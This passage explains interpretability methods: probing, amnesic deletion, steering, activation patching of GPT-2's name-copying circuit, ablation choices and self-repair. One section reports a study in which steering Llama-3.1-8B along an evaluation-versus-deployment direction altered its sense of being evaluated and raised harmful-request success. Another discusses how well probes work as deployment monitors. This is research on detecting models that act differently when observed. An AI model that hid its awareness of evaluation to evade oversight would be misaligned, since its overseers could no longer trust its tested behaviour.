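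They first did this at BERT's last layer, on text with no words hidden, where the model's accuracy was about 94 per cent. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
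| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe found the start of a phrase far more often than chance, but deleting that information did not reduce word accuracy. Deleting part of speech reduced it by 32 percentage points, while deleting random directions reduced it by about 4. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the loss of word accuracy from deletion (0.085, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result shows that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information at that layer.

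BERT may use phrase boundaries in some conditions. Its accuracy fell when Elazar and colleagues hid the word it had to predict and deleted information about the boundaries at middle layers. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the method deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting dimensions at random did nearly as much damage.

Accuracy may also drop because the probe relies on features that merely correlate with the property, so deleting them removes something else the model needs. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations. They advise caution about causal interpretations and treat the deleted information as an approximation of the property.

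Later work supports that caution. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that the first deletion can damage features needed for the main task while leaving the targeted concept intact. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random deletions did more harm than the original method in two of three cases. Mean projection and LEACE, which delete more precisely, passed the same comparison with random deletions.

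### Probe accuracy and steering effects

Adding a probe's direction to the activations also tests whether the model responds to that direction. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence for the distinction between evaluation and deployment. For each layer, they used the difference between the average activations on evaluation and deployment prompts as the direction, and scored each prompt by its position along it.

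The highest AUROC was 0.86, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on questions about whether the model is under its developer's oversight. This is the best result from many layers in 36 model variants. That model's average across layers was 0.56, and in most models the best layer scored between 0.65 and 0.80. Models with more readable activations did not tell the two contexts apart better in their own answers (correlation −0.11, p = 0.54).

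Steering a single layer had little effect on how well three models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether conversations were evaluations, changing the AUROC of their judgements by at most 0.017. Steering layers 4, 9 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together lowered that AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction of matched size changed it by only 0.009. The same intervention raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while the random direction lowered it by 2.5 points. It also raised a score on the oversight questions from −0.05 to 0.945, and the model labelled every deployment question as an evaluation. With the random direction, the score was −0.235.

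Nayan and colleagues say that random directions reproduced none of these effects, which is fair when the direction is added but not when it is subtracted. The unsteered model labelled evaluation conversations as evaluations 11.5 percentage points more often than it did deployment conversations. Subtracting the learned direction shrank this gap by 6.0 points, and the random control shrank it by 5.3.

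The single-layer and three-layer steering tests also used different models, so the difference in their results could be due to the number of layers, the total size of the push or the model. Neither test used the small model with the 0.86 probe. Gemma2-9B-Instruct has both a single-layer steering result and a logistic probe with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the steering used a difference in averages, and a probe built that way stayed near chance in the same test as the logistic probe. The experiment therefore didn't steer along the direction that the accurate probe had found.

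### Why a good probe can be a poor control

The best direction for reading a property can differ from the best one for changing it, even when the model uses the property. Suppose neuron 2 equals n, a number that depends on prompt length and ranges from −5 to 5. Neuron 1 equals n + 1 on evaluation prompts and n on deployment prompts. Neuron 1 alone is a poor guide to the prompt type because n varies much more than the difference of 1. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is always exactly 1 or 0, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect probe. But the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) changes neuron 2 as much as neuron 1, although neuron 2 encodes only prompt length.

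The classic linear discriminant points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ describes how activations vary together within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. The direction corrects for variation within classes when λ is small and approaches that of Δμ as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker set the steering strength so that every direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally.

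The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), three models and ten depths. Tests that steer only along an accurate probe's direction can therefore understate how much a model responds to a concept.

This doesn't explain the weak single-layer results of Nayan and colleagues, who already steered along differences in averages. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer other possible reasons. They approximate the effect of a small push along a direction as the product of three factors: how strongly the output reacts to a push in that direction, how much room the context leaves to make the concept's words more likely, and whether the push favours those words over others. A low value for any of them makes the effect small. In four models, the output's sensitivity,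 the first factor, was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions, and these directions changed with the context.

### Uses of an association

An association can support a prediction whatever its cause. In the invented toxicity data, 18 per cent of replies are toxic when the neuron is active and 5.3 per cent when it is not, so someone could use the neuron to choose which replies to check. The prediction holds only while the mix of prompts stays the same. If every prompt were about politics, the rate would be 20 per cent whether or not the neuron was active.

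The same condition applies to monitoring, where a probe runs alongside a deployed model and flags certain activations. An operator can't work out from AUROC alone what share of the flags will be correct. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is one the operator wants to find, and the probe catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 prompts it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable if flagged prompts then go through a second check that takes little time or compute.

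A probe can also help researchers choose where to intervene. Shafran and Geva found that the output was 37.6 per cent more sensitive to probe directions than to random ones, which is some reason to test probe directions first. The output was more sensitive still to directions computed from differences in averages, by 26.4 per cent over the probes. When they restricted probe training to the directions that strongly affect the output, steering improved by 17 to 118 per cent across models, and accuracy at detecting the concept fell by about 3 per cent.

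## Removing or swapping one component

A probe can suggest which component to test, but the researcher has to change the component to learn whether it affects the output. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) changes one component at a time to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

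### How the model picks a name

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Each extra unit multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

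Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than probability because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also excludes components that make every name more likely. But a patch can improve the score just by lowering the wrong name's logit.

Patching also requires an altered prompt. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template and inserted three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no obvious answer. The procedure for one head is then:

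1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the head's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute their results as usual, and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
4. Subtract this from the logit difference in the unpatched run.

A drop shows that the head affects the answer, but not by which route. To find the route, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which sends the replacement value along chosen connections only. They began with the connections that lead from each head to the output without passing through another head. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 (the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero) caused a large drop. These heads mostly attend to the correct name, meaning that they draw information from its position, and copy that name to the output.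 Wang and colleagues then patched only the connections into these three heads to find what influences them, and continued backwards in the same way. This produced a circuit of 26 heads.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has already occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition with help from the previous token heads |
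| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Affect the output more when the name movers are disabled |

This detailed pathway claim led to a prediction about new prompts. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts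 without knowing the circuit. The result supports the general account, in which repetition determines the answer, more than it supports the role of any particular head.

### Noising, denoising and interaction

The four steps above are an example of noising, and the reverse experiment is denoising. Let *a* be the original prompt, *a′* the altered prompt and M(a) the head's activation on the original. Y(a, M(a′)) is the logit difference when the model runs on the original prompt with the head's activation replaced by its value on the altered prompt. Y always compares the two names in the original prompt.

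- Noising effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))
- Interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

Component A therefore has an interaction of 0 − 1 = −1 in the OR gate and 1 − 0 = +1 in the AND gate. A negative interaction means that giving the component its original value adds less when the rest of the model also runs on the original prompt.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, calculated these quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For the name mover L9H9, the denoising effect was 2.575 and the interaction was −2.281, so the noising effect was their sum, 0.294. Inserting L9H9's original output into an altered run shifts the model's prediction towards "Mary" over "John" by 2.575, but replacing that output in an otherwise intact run shifts it the other way by only 0.294.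 This may be partly because other heads compensate.

The relevant figure is 0.294 for how the working model would perform with L9H9 corrupted, and 2.575 for whether L9H9 can output the name. The second figure doesn't measure L9H9's contribution alone because, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a saved activation already reflects everything that earlier layers did with the original prompt. L9H9 outputs "Mary" partly because earlier heads detected the repeated "John", so denoising L9H9 also restores the results of their computation.

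Papers use overlapping names for these effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined the *natural indirect effect* as the change in the outcome when the treatment stays at its baseline but the mediator takes the value it would have had under the treatment. If the altered prompt is the baseline, this is the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention and call that quantity the *pure indirect effect*, using "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect.

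Researchers who use Pearl's definition can still measure the noising arrangement. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias with the unedited sentence as their baseline. They ran the model on "The nurse said that" while setting neurons to their values from "The man said that", and reported the proportional change in the output. Readers comparing two papers should therefore check which prompt the rest of the model was processing.

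### Why interaction is normal in transformers

Each head adds its output to the residual stream. A *skip connection* carries the existing total past the head, so patching the head changes what it adds but not what the skip connection carries.

Let h be the head's output and r everything else in the total at that layer, with h′ and r′ for their values on the altered prompt. Let Ψ be the calculation that the later layers perform on the total. Then:

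- Noising effect = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)
- Denoising effect = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′)

The two effects can differ because Ψ is nonlinear. The later layers rescale the total, compute attention weights from it and pass it through neurons with nonlinear responses. If Ψ were linear, both effects would depend only on h − h′ and would be equal. Suppose, for example, that the total is a single number and Ψ squares it. The altered prompt gives r′ = 0 and h′ = 0, and the original gives r = 3 and h = 1. The denoising effect is 1² − 0² = 1, the noising effect is 4² − 3² = 7 and the interaction is 6.

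Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula:

Interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and H̄ is the average curvature of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) over the region between the runs. In the example, the interaction is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes add. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in a trained transformer, although the interaction can be very small when the prompts are similar.

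An interaction can also account for an entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then works with them to fight a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

Some benchmarks for interpretability methods contain almost no interaction. They use small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from hand-written programs, with each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. Good results on such a benchmark are weak evidence that a method will work on a trained language model.

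### Heads that each measure misses

Ranking heads by noising can produce a very different list from ranking them by denoising. The table shows the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means identical rankings. In the year task, the model must continue a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

| Task | Change in the altered prompt | GPT-2 small | Larger GPT-2 model |
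|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 | – |
| Indirect object | The two names swap places | 0.919 | – |
| Later year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (XL) |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 | 0.15 (medium) |

These correlations cover every head, including many whose effects are probably close to zero and whose order means little. But the two measures also differ on heads that matter, as the results for GPT-2 small with three unrelated names show. Ranks run from 1 to 144, and rounding causes small discrepancies.

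| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Interaction | Noising (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |

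Noising understates the importance of heads that copy names. Replacing L9H6's activation even raises the logit difference, by 0.473, which makes the head look harmful. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, which detect repetition, among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranks only L5H5 that high. This is probably because these heads affect which position the name movers copy from, and the altered prompt has other names in those positions. Restoring an induction head may shift the name movers' attention towards "Alice", but this has little effect on the difference between "Mary" and "John".

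Swapping the two names instead would bring the rankings much closer together, but it would hide part of the mechanism. Both prompts would then repeat a name, so patching would no longer remove the information that a repetition occurred. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 under noising with this altered prompt. A small interaction is therefore not enough reason to prefer one altered prompt to another.

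In medical statistics, *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argued that interaction can be informative and is not just a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of interaction in models. In this circuit, the sign of the interaction follows the known groups fairly well. It is negative for all three name movers and positive for all nine heads that detect repetition.

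But the sign of an interaction is not enough to tell what a head does. L10H10's noising effect barely changes when the researchers also patch all three name movers, which suggests that they don't duplicate its work, even though its interaction is negative. The interpretation also relied on groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified by hand, and most models have no such list.

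### Removing groups of heads

Adding up single-head results does not give the effect of removing a group. The noising effects of the 26 circuit heads sum to about 5.66, but patching all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75.

The effects of patching components separately may not add up to the effect of patching them together, partly because some heads pass information to others. Patching L5H5 alone lowers the score by 1.082 and patching L8H6 alone lowers it by 1.214, but patching both lowers it by about 1.79 rather than 2.30, because L8H6 depends on information from L5H5 and heads like it. When components overlap in function, the sum can instead underestimate the joint effect. In the year task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, a sum of 0.891, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107.

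Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they compared the circuit with the rest of the model's heads. In each case they replaced the heads' activations with those from the matched altered prompt.

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads does less damage than replacing the circuit alone, and this was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. If the effects added, replacing all the heads would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. When the circuit is intact, the outside heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Without the circuit they lower it by about 1.08, so replacing them too recovers part of the loss. A claim that the outside heads help or hurt the model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the circuit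 is intact.

This also complicates the usual test of a circuit, which is to ablate everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues passed reasonably well, with a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, although it leaves out heads that affect the answer in both directions.

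The researchers therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed similarly. The smaller circuit failed this test more easily. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the 26-head circuit and the full model as much as 3.09 apart, so the study did not establish that the circuit contains every route to the answer.

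### Choosing the replacement value

Most of the results above come from replacing a component's activation with one from a matched prompt, but the circuit tests and the year-task ablations replace it with an average over altered prompts, so the two groups of results measure different effects.

| Replacement | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if someone deletes everything the component adds, including any constant part? |
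| Mean over a set of inputs | What happens if the component loses whatever varies across that set? |
| Value from a randomly chosen input (resample ablation) | What happens if the component carries information about the wrong input? |
| Value from a matched altered prompt | How much does the output depend on the component's response to this particular change? |
| Best constant (optimal ablation) | How well could the model do if the component's output could not depend on the input? |

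In mean ablation, the choice of inputs to average over matters as much as the decision to use a mean. Wang and colleagues, who had found that zero ablation gave noisy results, averaged over altered prompts when they tested their circuit. Every original prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over the originals would still have carried the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately within each sentence template, because a given position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

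*Optimal ablation for interpretability* uses the term *spoofing* for cases where a replacement inserts misleading information as well as deleting what the model needs. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by searching for the constant replacement that minimizes the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. No other replacement that ignores the input can make this average difference smaller, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better on average than the best constant.

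For the median component on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation. On this account, at least two-thirds of the damage that the other three methods measured for a typical component came from a bad replacement value rather than from lost information.

That is a good reason to use optimal ablation for questions about information. It is less suitable for predicting what deleting a component would do, because it measures the best case. The researcher also has to search for a new constant for every component and task. Redundancy remains a problem, because no replacement for A changes the OR gate's output while B is on.

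A finding can disappear when a component is replaced with different values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared how well circuits performed on the band of inputs used to extract them and on other bands. Under resample ablation, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it vanished and reversed direction in two models. The paper concludes that the resampled values produced the apparent specialisation. The mean-ablation comparison is less informative for the larger models because the baseline had almost no accuracy left.

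The replacement value also affects which components a search finds. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ablating single heads could identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the AUROC ranged from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation.

Showing that a component is irrelevant requires a stricter test than showing that it matters. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that setting an irrelevant component to any value it takes on ordinary training text, not just its mean, should leave the model's behaviour intact. The study used means anyway, because early results showed that the stricter test was much harder to pass. Its circuits therefore omit components whose variation might still matter, although the paper argues that the loss from using means is not too serious.

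### The claim that one patch supports

Removal and recovery tests are more informative together than alone. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used both to choose sets of heads in Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads. They gave the model prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, and measured how the number of Bs shifted its preference between two answer words. They scored each set by how much of this shift disappeared when they zeroed the heads, and by how closely they could reproduce the shift by patching in average activations from prompts with the other count.

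When the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 90.6 per cent of the shift, and patching that head reproduced the shift with an average error of 2.6 per cent. When the Cs came first, zeroing 12 heads removed only 65.5 per cent. Sets of eight heads chosen for one ordering sometimes worked on another and sometimes left a larger error than not patching. Li and colleagues therefore use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for the tests they ran.

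They also tested whether the results carried over to ordinary language by having the model decide which of two statements had more reports in its favour. Zeroing eight heads selected using only letter prompts lowered accuracy on this task by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers. This supports a claim about the second task because the researchers ran the intervention on that task too.

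The noising experiment on L9H9 supports a counterfactual claim about indirect-object prompts built from these templates. If the head received its activation from a matched prompt with three unrelated names, while the rest of GPT-2 small ran on the original prompt, the logit difference would fall by 0.294 on average. The reported confidence interval implies that this effect has a standard deviation of about 0.6 across prompts, twice the average, so the patch probably raises the logit difference on some prompts.

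The denoising experiment supports the pathway claim that L9H9 has a working route to the output, and path patching shows that this route does not need to pass through another head. These results do not establish L9H9's share of the behaviour. Dividing each effect by the model's usual logit difference of 3.56 would put that share at 8 per cent for noising and 72 per cent for denoising.

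## When other components compensate

A small ablation effect, such as the noising effect of 0.294 for the name mover L9H9, doesn't show that a component contributed nothing. Ablating a component changes the input to every later layer, so later components may produce different activations. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the component's own contribution with the response of later components. *Compensation*, also called self-repair, occurs when that response preserves part of the behaviour.

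Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. When a researcher ablates the head, the logit falls by only 0.2, because later components compensate for the other 0.3. If they compensated for the full 0.5, the ablation would not change the logit.

### Overdetermination and preemption

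Mueller uses the rock-throwers Suzy and Billy to distinguish two ways a counterfactual test can miss a cause. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered it. The OR gate has this structure, so removing one cause at a time reveals none of them.

In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's is only a backup. The equivalent in a network is a component that, while active, cancels the effect of a backup. Removing the backup changes nothing, so ablation misses it. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would still find the first component, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup is complete, like Billy's rock, removing the first component doesn't change the output either, so ablation misses both.

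A researcher can distinguish preemption from the OR gate by measuring the other components during the ablation. In preemption, the backup's contribution changes when the first component is removed. In the OR gate, B writes 1 whether or not A is present, so the researcher cannot tell from the rest of the model that A mattered.

The choice of prompts can create overdetermination. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which activate a later component that predicts country names. On prompts that contain both kinds of term, ablating either neuron alone may have little effect. On prompts that contain only one kind, ablating the neuron that detects it would show that the neuron matters.

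### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found large-scale compensation in a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. On each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer one at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts from the same dataset.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next word, with all other layers held at their intact values. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond. The direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. They had expected the total effect to be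 at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To find out why, they measured every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation, and saw two kinds of response. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the preferred word in the intact model, lowered it less after an ablation. Attention layers supplied more of the compensation for early ablations, and MLP layers supplied almost all of it for ablations at layer 23.

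At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3. The amount restored was fairly predictable at layer 23, where a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show that ablating a layer can have zero total effect whether the layer makes no net contribution to the output or produces all of it. In the first model, a later layer always writes the negative of whatever the first layer writes, so the output is 0 with or without the first layer. In the second, the later layer writes nothing while the first is working but supplies the missing value when the first is ablated, so the output stays the same.

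Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that the rest learns to work without them. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed compensation, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

### Noisy repair of single heads

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs with smaller ablations and ordinary text. They ablated individual attention heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens (words or word fragments) of general training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest.

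When the researchers ablated heads in the later layers of these models, later components often compensated to some degree, but the amount varied so much that Rushing and Nanda rejected any rule such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired". For the same head, later components sometimes restored little of the loss and sometimes more than all of it, in which case the model's prediction improved after the ablation. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects on some tokens, but these did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit when the researchers ablated the head.

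Part of the compensation came from *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales the final residual stream before the model computes its logits. LayerNorm divides the stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the factor falls to S′ and the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number. If nothing else responds, then:

Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

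Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, its replacement has no direct effect, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone offsets 0.19 of the head's contribution, even though no other component took over its function.

The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and they advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30 per cent as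 a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda propose is *anti-erasure*. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later component N responds to P's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found individual neurons that behave like N. One of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP layer offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases they examined.

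The neurons responsible for self-repair differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation does follow a simple rule, and that ordinary ablations obscure it because they disturb each prompt by a different, uncontrolled amount. They tested one model each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, all with seven to nine billion parameters, by asking whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" differs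 from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

Take a component whose activation is a single number, a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. Let m be the midpoint between them and let Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The *dose* of a replacement value v is then:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the component at its usual value, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Here are the doses for an invented neuron that writes 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one:

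| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation doesn't make this neuron neutral. On the true statement, it pushes the activation past the value for "false", and on the false statement, it exaggerates the signal the neuron already carried. Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the neuron's average over the dataset were 3, the dose on this true statement would be −0.5. For another pair, with values of 4.5 and 3.5, it would be −2, because the same distance produces a stronger dose when the two values are close together.

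Ahmad and colleagues first looked for neurons that carried the verdict, which they call the *core*. They measured the margin by which each model preferred the right answer, summed over both statements in a pair. In Llama, giving one neuron its value from the partner statement reduced this margin from 7.78 to 3.67 (52.7 per cent). In each of the other models, doing the same to two neurons at once reduced it by 53.9 to 56.6 per cent. The rest of the model could change in response to this noising, so the measured effects already include any compensation.

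They then held the core at several doses and, at each one, measured how much the verdict depended on a given later direction. To do this they gave the direction its value from the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. (For the partner run, they set the core to the mirror-image value on the other side of the midpoint.) The proposed law is that this contribution, E, changes in a straight line with the dose:

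E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the direction's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, where the core doesn't distinguish the two statements. The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of dose. A direction with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive slope is a *relay*.

A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, has an own value of −0.404 on true statements and a slope of −0.399. The law predicts that it contributes −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 with the core at the midpoint and about zero with the core fully swapped. The measured contributions were −0.77 in the intact model and +0.02 after the full swap. The neuron lowers the margin in the intact model, and the swap stops it from doing so. Someone who saw only the swap would record a gain of 0.79 and might call the neuron a backup.

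Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new tests at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65 per cent (Mistral) and 91 per cent (Llama) of the variance in the new results.

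### Released opposition or triggered repair

On this account, the ablation may only release an opposition that was already operating, rather than trigger a repair. This also explains how a counterweight can support the right answer. At a dose of −1 the core carries the wrong signal, so a component that works against the core pushes towards the right answer, and it can do so with the same slope it had in the intact model.

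A counterweight does not always lower the margin overall. One neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has an own value of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 when the core is fully swapped. Under the law, the neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model because two influences nearly cancel, although it looks like a dormant backup that switches on when the core is swapped.

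Rushing and Nanda discuss a different possibility, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each successive layer reduces the remaining error in the model's prediction. An early head that completes a task may also signal that the task is done, and without that signal a later head does the task instead. They regard this as speculative. Some heads contribute less when researchers feed a head's own output back into it, as the hypothesis would suggest, but heads that perform basic operations such as copying the previous token don't seem to have backups.

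A head that switched on only after the core's signal had fallen far enough would give a flat response followed by a rise. The roughly straight lines are evidence against a sharp switch at the same dose on every prompt. But the tests compare averages over hundreds of pairs, and these could also be smooth if each prompt had a sharp switch at a different dose. The new doses also lay between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. A quadratic curve through the original three points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, though the curvature barely changed the slopes.

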